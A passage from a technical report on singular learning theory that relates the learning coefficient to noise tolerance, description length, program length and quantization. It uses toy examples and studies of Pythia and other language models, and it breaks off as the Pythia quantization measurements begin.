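Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the data follow y = x plus noise, with inputs whose average square is 1. The excess loss is (ab − 1)². The network computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and the excess loss is zero at both. Near either point we can use ab − 1 as one of the two coordinates. The excess loss is the square of that coordinate and doesn't depend on the other, so λ = 1/2 at both points.

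With errors σx and σy on the two weights, where x and y are now independent standard Gaussian variables, the product misses its target by

(a + σx)(b + σy) − 1 = σ(bx + ay) + σ²xy.

The average of its square is exactly (a² + b²)σ² + σ⁴, which equals 2σ² + σ⁴ at (1, 1) and 100.01σ² + σ⁴ at (10, 0.1). With σ = 0.05, the loss rises on average by 0.005 at the first point and by 0.25 at the second. At the second point, an error of 0.05 is half the size of the second weight, and the first weight multiplies the effect of that error by ten.

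Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 maps the neighbourhood of (1, 1) to the neighbourhood of (10, 0.1). This is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so it can't change λ, by the result of Lau and colleagues described earlier. It does change the shape of the noise, because equal errors of size σ around (10, 0.1) correspond to errors of σ/10 in a and 10σ in b around (1, 1). The result of adding equal noise to every weight therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

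In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) use the ReLU rescaling described earlier to argue against the idea that flat minima explain why networks generalize. They apply it to a whole hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights by α and dividing the second layer's by α. This divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². At any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, rescaling can therefore make the largest curvature and the trace arbitrarily large. In a deeper network, it can make many of the curvatures large at once. Rescaling doesn't change the function or how well it generalizes, so high curvature alone can't be a sign of poor generalization.

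Worst-case sharpness is just as easy to manipulate. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its length equals the size of change that the sharpness test allows. A change of that size can then set the whole layer to zero, which makes the network's output constant. In the two-weight example, a change of length 0.1 is enough to do this at (10, 0.1) and raises the loss by 1, while the same result at (1, 1) takes a change of length 1.

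They also show that using the full volume instead of the curvature does not solve the problem, because the connected low-loss region around any such minimum has infinite volume. For (ab − 1)², the region is a strip around the curve ab = 1, and its width in the b direction is 2√ε/a. Its area between a = 1 and a = A is 2√ε ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. The LLC avoids this because it depends only on the volume inside a small ball. In balls of equal radius, the strip is about seven times as wide at (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1), but both widths shrink in proportion to √ε, so the volumes differ only in the constant c.

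Noise tolerance still matters if the stored weights of a real network are going to be disturbed. Weights of (1, 1) tolerate noise better than (10, 0.1), and rescaling can improve the tolerance without retraining. Suppose the curvatures of the first layer add up to T₁ and those of the second to T₂. After rescaling by α, the trace is T₁/α² + α²T₂, which reaches its minimum of 2√(T₁T₂) when the two terms are equal. For the solution at (10, 0.1), this gives α = 0.1, which brings the weights back to (1, 1) and reduces the increase in loss from noise by a factor of about 50 without changing the LLC.

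LLC estimates are less stable under rescaling than λ itself, because the penalty that holds the samples near the trained weights applies equally to every weight. The only positive curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and 200 at (10, 0.1). By the soft-count formula from the previous section, an ideal sampler with τr² = 100 gives nearly the same estimate at both points, 0.499 and 0.500. With τr² = 0.01, it gives 0.02 at the first and 0.33 at the second. When τr² is small, the estimate changes under rescaling, much as the noise tolerance does.

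### When a low λ does mean high tolerance

The clearest cases are solutions where the Hessian is zero. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, where λ = 1/4, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ raises the expected loss by exactly 3σ⁶, because the square of the noise in w₁ averages σ² and the fourth power of the noise in w₂ averages 3σ⁴. At σ = 0.1 the increase is 0.000003, compared with 0.02 for w₁² + w₂². This tolerance shrinks quickly as the noise grows, since doubling σ multiplies the increase by 64 instead of 4.

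There is a general inequality behind this. Suppose the lowest-order terms of the excess loss have total degree p, so that p = 2 for a solution with any curvature and p = 6 for w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin. Small noise then costs an amount proportional to σ^p. The earlier argument for λ ≤ d/2 carries over, with the distance raised to the power p instead of squared. It shows that λ is at most d/p, which we can rearrange as

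p ≤ d/λ.

At a minimum of the loss, p is always even. If λ is more than d/4, p must be 2, so the increase in loss from noise grows as σ². If λ is lower, p can be higher but may still be 2. For example, the loss 1000w₁² has a low λ and p = 2.

The expected loss can grow with different powers of σ at two solutions with the same λ. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero at both the origin and (0.5, 0), and λ is 1/4 at both. Gaussian noise raises the expected loss by 3σ⁶ at the origin and by 0.75σ⁴ + 3σ⁶ at (0.5, 0), which is 26 times as much when σ = 0.1.

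Trained networks have at least some curved directions, so p is 2 and the trace determines the effect of small noise. Higher-order terms matter only when the noise is larger. Ji and colleagues explain that under random noise of size r, the odd-order terms cancel and the first correction is proportional to r⁴. This correction is positive if the loss rises faster than a parabola and negative if the loss levels off. In Pythia-1B, it was largest relative to the quadratic term between training steps 128 and 512, and it shrank afterwards.

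### Noise tests on the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested noise directly on the Pythia language models, using the checkpoints and LLC estimates from their compression study. They added two kinds:

- absolute noise, which adds a Gaussian error of standard deviation σ to every weight
- relative noise, which adds an error of standard deviation σ times the weight's own size

The critical σ is the noise level at which the loss has risen by 0.5 nats, the study's main tolerance, so a lower critical σ means a more fragile network. If networks with a higher LLC are more fragile, the critical σ should fall as the estimated LLC rises.

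The relationship largely held for relative noise, but there was no clear trend across the models for absolute noise. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the weights change in size during training, so the same absolute noise disturbs them more at some checkpoints than at others.

The explanation is plausible, and the two-weight network shows how it can work. Relative noise replaces a and b by a(1 + σx) and b(1 + σy). The average loss is then 2σ² + σ⁴ wherever ab = 1, whether the weights are (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). In general, relative noise raises the average loss by ½σ² Σ w_i² H_ii to leading order. When a rescaling multiplies a weight by α, it divides that weight's curvature by α², so the product w_i² H_ii stays the same. Changing the balance between layers therefore changes the effect of absolute noise but not that of relative noise.

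But relative noise is not independent of coordinates in general. For the earlier example (u + v − 1)², the result is the opposite.

| Excess loss | Solution | λ | Cost of absolute noise | Cost of relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab − 1)² | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 2σ² + σ⁴ | 2σ² + σ⁴ |
| (ab − 1)² | (10, 0.1) | 1/2 | 100.01σ² + σ⁴ | 2σ² + σ⁴ |
| (u + v − 1)² | (0.5, 0.5) | 1/2 | 2σ² | 0.5σ² |
| (u + v − 1)² | (100, −99) | 1/2 | 2σ² | 19,801σ² |

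At (100, −99), two large weights nearly cancel, so a small relative error in either one destroys the cancellation. The more sensible kind of noise for the comparison depends on the kind of redundancy in the network.

The Pythia tests involved one such choice of coordinates. Each layer of these models normalizes its input and multiplies it by learned gains. Before adding noise, Urdshals and colleagues folded these gains into the weight matrices that follow, which leaves the function unchanged. After folding, an absolute error of σ on a weight has the same effect as an error of σ/g on the original weight, where g is the gain. The critical σ for absolute noise would therefore have been different without the folding.

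The trend for relative noise is weak evidence about λ itself. The LLC estimate rises throughout training in most of these models, and the critical σ follows much the same curve whether it is plotted against the estimate or the training step. Any other quantity that rises steadily during training would also appear to predict the critical σ. Separating the effect of the LLC from that of training time would require comparing models that have trained for equally long but have different LLCs.

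An ideal sampler with a strong localization penalty gives an LLC estimate proportional to the Hessian trace. If the estimates here were proportional to the trace, and if the loss were quadratic up to 0.5 nats, the critical σ for absolute noise would have been inversely proportional to the square root of the estimate. It showed no clear trend, which suggests that at least one of these conditions fails. One likely reason is that the samples had excess losses of several nats, far outside the region where the trace describes the loss.

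### Sensitivity over the course of pretraining

A language model's loss keeps falling as pretraining continues, but the model can become less robust to changes in its weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added Gaussian noise to each weight in fixed proportion to the spread of its initial distribution. This noise is absolute, since its size doesn't depend on the trained weights.

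For a fixed noise level, the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) grew steadily with the amount of pretraining. Perplexity without noise fell with more pretraining, so the increase in loss must also have grown. Every model finished training with a learning rate of zero, so differences in the final learning rate can't be the cause.

With more training, the perplexity of the noisy models first fell and then rose. To leading order, the loss of a noisy model is L + ½σ² Tr(H), where L is the loss without noise. Perplexity starts to rise when the second term grows faster than the first falls. More noise gives the second term more weight, so the rise should start earlier, and it did.

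To explain why longer training can make a model more fragile, Springer and colleagues analyze a linear model that learns its features one after another, and show that it becomes more sensitive as it learns them. The same happens in the two-weight network. Suppose the data contain a feature of strength s, so that the loss is (ab − s)². Before the network has learned the feature, both weights are near zero, and noise raises the loss by only σ⁴. Afterwards, if the two weights are equal, noise raises it by 2sσ² + σ⁴. A network that goes on to learn weaker features adds another such term for each one, even when the feature reduces the loss only slightly.

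Springer and colleagues did not estimate the LLC, so their results don't show whether λ rose along with the sensitivity. Under the formula λμ̄σ², sensitivity can rise because more directions are curved or because the curved directions get steeper. Ji and colleagues found signs of steepening in the components of Pythia-1B that complete brackets. As these components became more important to the model's predictions, the loss mostly grew steeper in directions that were already constrained, which raised the trace without raising the number of constrained directions. In the grokking networks described earlier, the trace rose while the LLC estimate fell.

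Ji and colleagues, though, found that components became less fragile over most of training. They measured each component's trace on bracket strings, scaling the weights by their typical size at the final checkpoint so that a given disturbance was the same size at every checkpoint. The trace fell by a median factor of 9.4 before rising again late in training. After that fall, a component could tolerate about three times as much noise for the same rise in loss. About four fifths of the changes in a component's trace came from changes in other components' weights. A disturbance does more damage if later layers respond more strongly to the component's output or if earlier layers send it larger inputs, and the late rise came from larger inputs.

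The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different stages of training. Pythia-1B finished at about 300 tokens per weight. Springer and colleagues show their main results for 30-million-weight models, which ranged from about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight. The late rise in Pythia-1B could be the start of the trend seen in the smaller models, or it could be an effect of the learning rate, which was still falling at that point. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which strong noise during training tends to lead to wide basins, and weaker noise to deeper ones with a lower loss. A falling learning rate reduces this noise. The studies also measured different things. One disturbed whole models and scored them on web text, while the other looked at single components on an artificial task.

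Fine-tuning is a more practical test than random noise. It moves the weights in directions chosen to improve a new task, and neither the trace nor the largest curvature predicts exactly how this will affect the old one. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models with a fixed learning rate, the damage to the original ability again grew with pretraining. They saw something similar in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and on several general benchmarks it did no better than one pretrained on half as many tokens. These versions came from a single training run, so their learning rates differed. The larger OLMo-2-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens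 per weight, compared with about 2,500 where the decline began in OLMo-1B.

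## The coefficient as a description length

A network's tolerance for random noise depends on how steep the loss is, which λ doesn't measure. The number of bits needed to describe a network depends on the near-optimal volume, meaning how much of weight space would perform about equally well, and λ is the exponent of that volume.

### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same untrained network, and the sender wants to transmit a dataset. The sender can train the network, transmit its weights and then transmit the data in a code based on the trained network's predictions. An outcome to which the network gives probability p has a code of length −log p, so n data points take nL_n(w) in total. This is a two-part code, and the minimum description length principle is to prefer the model that minimizes its total length. The idea goes back at least to a 1968 paper on classification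 by Wallace and Boulton, which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) cites.

More precise weights lengthen the first part and shorten the second. Take n = 1,000,000 tosses of a coin whose unknown probability of heads is close to 1/2. The sender can mark off values between 0 and 1 at a spacing h, pick the mark nearest to the observed frequency of heads and send its number, which takes log₂(1/h) bits. The loss has curvature 4 here, so rounding adds an average of nh²/6 nats to the code for the tosses, and the total is shortest at h = √(3/n), or about 0.0017. That gives 577 marks, so sending the number takes 9.2 bits, and rounding adds another 0.7 bits.

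With marks ten times closer together, it would take 3.3 more bits to specify a mark and save at most 0.7 bits in encoding the tosses. With marks ten times farther apart, it would take 3.3 fewer bits to specify a mark but up to 71 more to encode the tosses. The best spacing is proportional to 1/√n because n tosses determine the probability only to within about 1/√n.

By the same reasoning, each weight in a regular model with d weights takes about ½ log n, so the whole model takes (d/2) log n. Jorma Rissanen made this result the basis of the field. The curvatures change only the constant term. As Urdshals and colleagues note, a rectangular grid with spacing proportional to 1/√n is enough to achieve this length, and the leading term is the same whatever the data look like.

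### Flat minima and bits-back

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber applied description length to neural networks in their 1997 paper on flat minima. They looked for a large box in weight space in which the error stays low. The weights need to be specified only precisely enough to fall inside the box, so a larger box allows a shorter description and, they argued, better generalization.

The edges of their box run parallel to the weight axes, but valleys usually run at an angle to them. For the earlier loss (u + v − 1)², the low-loss region at tolerance ε is a diagonal strip whose area is proportional to √ε, while the largest box that fits inside it around a given solution has area ε. The box's description length therefore grows as log(1/ε), as it would for a regular solution with two weights. A description length based on the strip's area would grow only half as fast.

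Hinton and van Camp had found a way around this in 1993, which they did not present as a matter of valleys. Their sender doesn't transmit one best setting but draws the weights at random from a distribution Q concentrated on good settings. A code based on a fixed distribution P, which the receiver also knows, takes −log P(w) plus a term for the precision of the weights. However, drawing a random setting takes random bits, and the sender can use the bits of some other message for this purpose. After decoding the data, the receiver can repeat the training, work out Q and read that message off from the choice of weights. The sender gets back −log Q(w) plus the same precision term, so the net cost is

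log [Q(w)/P(w)].

In the bits-back argument, the precision of the weights cancels out of the net cost, so the sender can transmit them with as many digits as they like. If P is uniform over the weight space W and Q is uniform over the near-optimal region, the net cost is log(Vol(W)/V(ε)), whatever the shape or orientation of the region.

The average message is shortest when Q is the Bayesian posterior, and its length is then exactly the free energy. Watanabe's formula for the free energy is therefore also a formula for code length. For a singular model, it gives nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a bounded term, where w* is now a best-fitting setting in the whole of W. Using this code for a large network would require exact samples from the posterior, which SGLD is far from providing, as the earlier sections described.

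### The theorem for singular models

Urdshals and colleagues prove that an ordinary two-part code, without bits-back, can achieve the same leading terms. They assume that the set of possible outcomes is finite, that every distribution the network can produce gives each outcome at least some minimum probability, and that the data are independent draws from a distribution q that the network can reproduce exactly.

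1. For a tolerance ε, the sender and the receiver agree on a finite list of distributions. Every distribution the network can produce lies within a divergence of ε from one on the list.
2. Each distribution on the list has a code word of length log(Vol(W)/V(ε)), where V(ε) is the volume of all weight settings whose distributions lie within ε of it.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, picks the nearest one on the list and sends its code word.
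4. The sender transmits the data in a code based on that distribution.

A code with given word lengths in bits exists if the sum of 2^(−length) over its words is at most 1. Here each term is a region's share of weight space. The regions overlap, so the shares can add up to more than 1, and the proof relies on a careful choice of the list to limit this.

The list contains distributions rather than weight settings, so redundant settings share a code word. They make that code word shorter because they add to the volume of weights it represents.

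The redundancy R_n is the length of the whole message minus the length of a code based on q itself. It is the sum of the code word's length and the extra length needed to encode the data because the chosen distribution isn't q. Urdshals and colleagues set the tolerance to ε = a/n for some constant a, so it shrinks as the amount of data grows. The best-fitting distribution differs from q by a divergence of order 1/n, because n examples don't determine q exactly, and rounding to the list adds an error of the same order. The extra length for all n data points therefore stays bounded as n grows.

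That leaves the code word. The sender's choice from the list depends on the data, but it lies so close to q that the volume around it equals the volume around q up to constant factors in the tolerance. The volume law at ε = a/n then gives

R_n = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a term that stays bounded as n grows. The sender doesn't need to know λ. One list works for every q that the network can produce, and data from a distribution with a lower λ have a shorter code word automatically.

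For example, if a network has 1,000 weights and a million examples, log₂ n is 19.9 and the leading term is 997 bits when λ = 50. A regular solution has λ = 500, which makes the leading term 9,966 bits. The multiplicity matters much less at this sample size, since each unit of m above 1 shortens the description by 3.8 bits.

### Why the tolerance should shrink as 1/n

The coin's spacing of 1/√n corresponds to a tolerance of 1/n, because the excess loss grows as the square of the error. For a singular model, we can find the best tolerance ε in the same way, by balancing the length of the code word against the extra length of the encoded data. The code word takes about λ log(1/ε) nats plus a constant, and rounding to the list lengthens the encoded data by at most nε nats. The sum of the two is smallest at ε = λ/n.

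With λ = 50 and a million examples, the tolerance is 5 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing it by ten lengthens the code word by 166 bits and saves at most 65 bits on the data. Multiplying it by ten shortens the code word by 166 bits but can add 649 bits to the data.

The same holds for any schedule that departs from 1/n. If the tolerance shrinks faster, the code word keeps getting longer but the data part stops improving, because no list can remove the error that comes from having only n examples. If the tolerance shrinks more slowly, say as g(n)/n with g growing, the data part can grow in proportion to g(n), while the code word gets shorter by only λ log g(n).

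### Trading loss against complexity

A sender who compares two minima of the loss has to consider both parts of the message. To leading order, the length for each minimum is

nL(w*) + λ log n.

Suppose the simpler solution has λ = 20, and the more accurate one has λ = 100 and a loss 0.01 nats lower.

| Examples | Extra data cost of the simpler solution (bits) | Saving on its description (bits) | Shorter code |
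|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 797 | simpler |
| 10,000 | 144 | 1,063 | simpler |
| 91,400 | 1,319 | 1,318 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 14,427 | 1,594 | more accurate |

The length of a solution's description grows only with log n, while a difference in loss adds a fixed length for every example. With enough data, the solution with the lower loss therefore always has the shorter code. In a regular model, every minimum has λ = d/2, so the leading complexity term doesn't affect which minimum has the shorter code.

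Watanabe described these switches as phase transitions. In the toy superposition network from the first section, the loss fell and the estimated coefficient rose as Bayesian learning received more data. The same pattern appeared during SGD training on a fixed dataset, but Urdshals and colleagues say the theory explains only the Bayesian case.

The crossing point depends heavily on the terms the formula leaves out. Suppose the constant terms favour the simpler solution by another 1,000 nats, making its basin larger by a further factor of about 10^434. The crossing then moves from 91,400 to about 198,000 examples. If they favour the more accurate solution by 1,000 nats instead, the simpler one never has the shorter code. A difference of this size would not be surprising, since the ray estimates of basin volume earlier in the report varied by far more than 434 orders of magnitude. In *Programs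 as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) also expect the lower-order terms to matter when the models are programs, and call the coefficient a starting point for the theory.

### Why λ log n is not a file size

The estimated coefficients of the Pythia language models were in the hundreds. To apply the theorem to text, Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context of 2,048 tokens as one independent data point. Pythia's training data, about 300 billion tokens, then contains 146 million data points, so log₂ n is about 27. For an estimated coefficient of 200, λ log₂ n is about 5,400 bits, or less than 700 bytes, which is too little to store a working language model.

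The estimates are probably far from the true coefficients, which would explain part of the discrepancy, but even the true λ would not give the size of a file.

The constant term can be larger than the leading term. Suppose the solution of the network with 1,000 weights has 100 curved directions, which gives λ = 50, and 900 directions that are flat across the whole permitted range. Widening the range of every weight tenfold multiplies Vol(W) by 10^1000 and the near-optimal volume by 10^900. The code word gets 332 bits longer, a third of the 997-bit leading term, although λ and n haven't changed. For a regular solution, it would get 3,322 bits longer.

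For language models, the constant in the proof is so large that the theorem gives no useful bound for realistic amounts of data. The proof compares volumes around different distributions, and the factor C in this comparison is at least of the order of the number of possible outcomes. Pythia has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so there are about 10^9629 possible texts of 2,048 tokens. The bound on the code word's length then includes a constant of about 32,000λ bits, compared with 27λ bits for the leading term. This is a weakness of the proof technique, and the real constant may be far smaller, but no one has shown how large it is.

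The assumptions don't fit language models well either. No network reproduces the distribution of human text exactly, and successive pieces of text are not independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. They add that the framework doesn't yet cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or most measures of capability, which concern long outputs that depend on a prompt.

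The λ in the theorem is also the global coefficient, which may be lower than the local one at the trained solution. The local coefficient would apply if we restricted the weight space to a small ball around that solution, but the receiver would then need to know where the ball is, and the code word doesn't include its location. For practical compression of one trained network, Urdshals and colleagues use a less formal argument, which the next section examines.

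The theorem establishes that a short code exists, but it gives no practical way to write or read one, because nobody can build the codebook. If the code words are about 1,000 bits long, the codebook can have up to 2^1000 entries, or about 10^301, and finding the length of each code word requires estimating a volume in weight space, which is hard to do even once.

The description length is relative to an architecture that the receiver already has. In the contrived model from the first section, with a million examples, the leading term is 1.2 bits for the random lookup table (λ = 1/16) and 10 bits for the simple function (λ = 1/2). The table takes so few bits because it is part of the architecture, and the message only has to select it.

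### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer. Changing the computer changes this length by at most a constant, so it depends much less on arbitrary choices than λ does. If λ were close to a program length, λ would be a less arbitrary measure of complexity.

Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, prove an upper bound of this kind for Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table. For each combination of the current symbol and the machine's internal state, a row of the table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction in which to move. To get continuous weights, Clift and colleagues replace each entry with a probability distribution, from which the machine draws afresh whenever it consults the entry.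 With N symbols and M states, the table has NM rows with N + M free parameters each. They then prove that

λ ≤ ½(M + N) · c,

where c is the smallest product of states and symbols with which any machine can do the task. This product is the number of rows that the machine needs, so it measures the length of the program.

The bound holds because a program that uses few rows never reads the others, so their entries can take any values. For example, a table with 10 symbols and 20 states has 200 rows and 6,000 parameters, so a regular solution would have λ = 3,000. If a 12-row machine with 3 symbols and 4 states can do the task, λ is at most ½ · 30 · 12 = 180.

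Clift and colleagues also estimated λ by sampling for the small task of accepting a string if it contains the letter A. The table has 30 parameters, so half the parameter count is 15. At one solution at least 14 parameters are free, which gives λ ≤ 8. The estimates had large errors and ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on string length and temperature.

Program length only bounds λ from above, so λ may be much lower. Clift and colleagues point out that λ depends on how a program uses its symbols and states, not only on how many it uses. Two programs that compute the same function can therefore have different local coefficients. To work out what the difference depends on, Murfet and Troiani consider errors in which the machine misreads an entry in its table. For each entry and input, they count how many single errors would change the final answer. The solution is regular only if these counts,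 taken as functions of the input, are linearly independent. If errors in one entry always have the same effect as errors in another, some direction combining the two parameters is flat to second order.

Error correction can lower the coefficient further. Suppose a program still gives the right answer after any C errors. A wrong answer then takes at least C + 1 errors, so if each error has a probability of order r, a wrong answer has a probability of order r^(C+1) at most. In this setup, the excess loss is comparable to the square of that probability, so its lowest-order terms have degree 2(C + 1) or more. The inequality λ ≤ d/p from the section on noise, where p is that degree, gives

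λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

For one program that detects the letter A, Murfet and Troiani list 30 possible kinds of error. When the program runs for two steps on strings of one or two letters, 24 of these errors never change the answer if they occur only once. If only the 24 corresponding parameters can vary, λ is at most 24/4 = 6, while half the number of parameters is 12.

Error correction usually makes a program longer, so this suggests that a longer program can have a lower λ than a shorter one for the same task. The result doesn't prove this, because it covers a restricted model in which noise can affect only the chosen entries. In the full model, errors can also affect the error-correcting part of the program, and Murfet and Troiani make no claim about λ there.

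Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, approaches the question from the side of prediction. He considers a Bayesian who starts with a uniform distribution over the weights in a box and predicts a series of N yes-or-no labels, updating after each one. The total loss of these predictions is itself a code length for the labels, in which the sender never transmits any weights. For any setting w* in the box and any tolerance ε, the expected total in bits satisfies

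total loss ≤ log₂(Vol(W)/V*(ε)) + Nε + total loss of w*,

where V*(ε) is the volume of settings whose log-probabilities differ from those of w* by at most ε on every possible input. The proof is short. The Bayesian's probability for the labels is an average over all settings, so it is at least the contribution from the region around w*. That region makes up a share V*(ε)/Vol(W) of the box, and each setting in it gives the labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives them.

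Unlike the theorem on two-part codes, this bound holds for any amount of data, has no unknown constant, and requires neither independent inputs nor a network that reproduces the data exactly. It applies even if the input distribution changes after training. However, the settings in the region must agree with w* on every input, not just on average over the training distribution, so the region is smaller and the description longer. Bushnaq leaves open whether the logarithm of V*(ε) follows a law like the one for λ, and whether sampling could estimate it.

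A similar bound holds for a Bayesian who averages over programs instead of weights, with the length of a program in place of the volume term. Bushnaq conjectures that one can translate between the two. In one direction, a mixture of programs should predict about as well as a mixture of networks, with an extra loss of roughly the length of a program that simulates the architecture. He thinks something like this is true. In the other direction, a mixture of networks would match a mixture of programs, with an extra loss that depends on what it takes to build a universal computer out of weights. He expects this to fail for many architectures, such as polynomials, but it may hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps.

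*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size and precision can simulate any Turing machine if its context is long enough. This establishes what transformers can compute, but the conjecture also requires short programs to occupy enough of weight space. Bushnaq found this harder to prove than he expected, and he isn't sure that the ability to simulate a universal computer is sufficient.

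## Quantization: predicted and measured bits per weight

Engineers routinely compress trained networks with quantization, a much simpler code than the one in the description-length theorem, whose codebook nobody can build. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values and stores only that value's index. Training usually takes 16 or 32 bits per weight, but 4 are often enough to run the finished model. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size and often makes the model faster, because a processor generating text spends much of its time reading weights from memory.

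If λ measures how precisely one has to specify the weights, a network with a higher λ should need more bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues turned this idea into a formula and compared its predictions with measurements on the Pythia models.

### From volume to bits

The simplest grid has values a fixed step h apart. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, there are about 2/h of these values, so each weight takes log₂(2/h) bits, and halving the step adds one bit per weight. The grid divides the space of all d weights into cells of width h.

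To be certain that rounding keeps the excess loss below a tolerance ε, it is enough that a whole cell around the trained solution fits inside the near-optimal region. Nobody can check this in a large network, so Urdshals and colleagues compare volumes instead. A cell has a volume proportional to h^d, and they require that this be no larger than V(ε). At the largest step that passes,

h^d ≈ ε^λ,

if we leave out the constant c and the logarithm. The number of grid values per weight is proportional to 1/h, so the critical number of bits per weight is

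b* ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

Multiplying both sides by d gives λ log₂(1/ε), the number of bits needed to locate the near-optimal region. The formula divides this total evenly among the weights. Each halving of the tolerance adds half a bit per weight in a regular solution, where λ = d/2, but a twentieth of a bit if λ is d/20.

### A large enough region can have the wrong shape

The volume condition is necessary, because a cell can't fit inside a region of smaller volume, but it isn't sufficient. Urdshals and colleagues call it a surrogate for the real condition.

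The loss w₁² on the square [−1, 1]² shows the difference. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the near-optimal region is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long, with area 0.04. A square cell of the same area is 0.2 wide, which gives 10 values per weight, or 3.3 bits. But this cell extends beyond the strip on both sides, and the loss at its edge is 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. A square cell that fits inside the strip can be at most 0.02 wide, which requires 100 values per weight, or 6.6 bits.

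The same calculation for the four losses from the section on volume gives the following.

| Excess loss | Bits per weight by volume | Bits per weight to fit | Cost of halving ε, by volume | Cost of halving ε, to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 6.82 | 7.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| w₁² | 3.32 | 6.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2.08 | 3.32 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1.20 | 2.21 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The two requirements are close for w₁² + w₂², which is regular. For w₁², the gap is much wider and grows as the tolerance ε falls. If the loss has any curvature, the cell width must shrink in proportion to √ε for the cell to fit across the steepest direction. Each halving of the tolerance then adds half a bit per weight, whatever λ is. More generally, if the lowest-order terms of the loss have degree p, each halving adds 1/p of a bit per weight. Since λ is at most d/p, the volume formula never gives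 a higher rate than 1/p, and it gives a lower rate whenever λ is less than d/p.

The volume formula gives the right total for w₁². Two weights at 3.32 bits each make 6.64 bits, and we could give all of them to w₁ and none to w₂, which can take any value. An even grid can't do this because it uses the same step for every weight. In real networks, flat directions usually combine many weights, and giving some weights more bits than others doesn't help much with those directions.

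### The average cost of rounding

Requiring the whole cell to fit is stricter than necessary, because few weights land at the edge of their cell. The usual estimate of the damage from rounding is an average. If the step is small compared with the range of the weights, the rounding error of a weight is about equally likely to be anywhere between −h/2 and h/2. Its average is zero and its variance is h²/12. Errors on different weights are roughly independent, so the formula for Gaussian noise, ½σ² Tr(H), applies with σ² = h²/12:

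average rise in loss ≈ h² Tr(H) / 24.

For a tolerance of ε, the largest step is therefore √(24ε/Tr(H)). The loss w₁² has a Hessian trace of 2, so at ε = 10⁻⁴ the largest step is 0.035, which requires 5.8 bits per weight. That is less than the 6.6 bits that guarantee a fit, but far more than the 3.3 bits calculated from the volume.

The two estimates nearly agree for a regular solution with many weights and about the same curvature in every direction. The volume depends on the product of the curvatures and the rounding estimate on their sum. Let A be the ordinary average of the curvatures and G their geometric mean. With many weights, rounding then takes more bits per weight than the volume suggests, by

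½ log₂(A/G) + 0.25.

The quarter of a bit remains even when the arithmetic mean of the curvatures, A, equals their geometric mean, G, because a cube's corners reach farther from its centre than the surface of a ball of the same volume. If half the curvatures are 100 and the other half are 0.01, A is about 50 and G is 1, so the gap is 3.1 bits per weight. If some curvatures are zero, each halving of the tolerance widens the gap by ½ − λ/d bits.

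The estimates also depend differently on λ. Suppose a solution has 2λ curved directions, all with curvature μ, so its trace is 2λμ. In the rounding estimate, doubling λ adds half a bit per weight, because the critical number of grid values is proportional to √λ. In the volume formula, doubling λ doubles the number of bits.

### Grid points other than the nearest

Rounding each weight to its nearest value ignores the other weights, which more advanced methods take into account. GPTQ, one of the most common, rounds some of the weights, adjusts the rest to cancel as much of the resulting error in the layer's output as possible, and then rounds those.

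The loss (u + v + s − 1)² is zero at the solution (0.27, 0.27, 0.46). On a grid with step 0.2, rounding each weight to the nearest grid point gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.4), which adds up to 0.8 and has a loss of 0.04. Rounding one weight at a time and adjusting the others to compensate avoids this loss. Rounding u to 0.2 leaves the sum 0.07 short, so v and s each increase by 0.035, to 0.305 and 0.495. Rounding v to 0.4 then adds 0.095, and subtracting that from s leaves exactly 0.4. The result, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), has no excess loss, although v has moved more than half a step from its original value.

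This suggests a better reading of the volume formula. If we place a grid at random, the average number of its points inside the near-optimal region is V(ε)/h^d. The formula therefore gives the step at which the region contains one grid point on average, wherever in the region that point may be. A method that searches for good grid points can take advantage of a long, thin region, while nearest rounding mostly can't. (Even then an average of one is no guarantee. For w₁², a grid with step 0.2 has a one in ten chance of putting a column of about ten points inside the strip, and otherwise it misses completely.)

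### The Pythia measurements

Urdshals and colleagues rounded each weight to the nearest value on a grid, using the checkpoints and LLC settings described earlier. For an even number n_q, the grid runs from −m to m in steps of m/(n_q/2 − 1), so n_q = 16 gives 15 values with a step of m/7. They clamped weights outside this range to the nearer endpoint.

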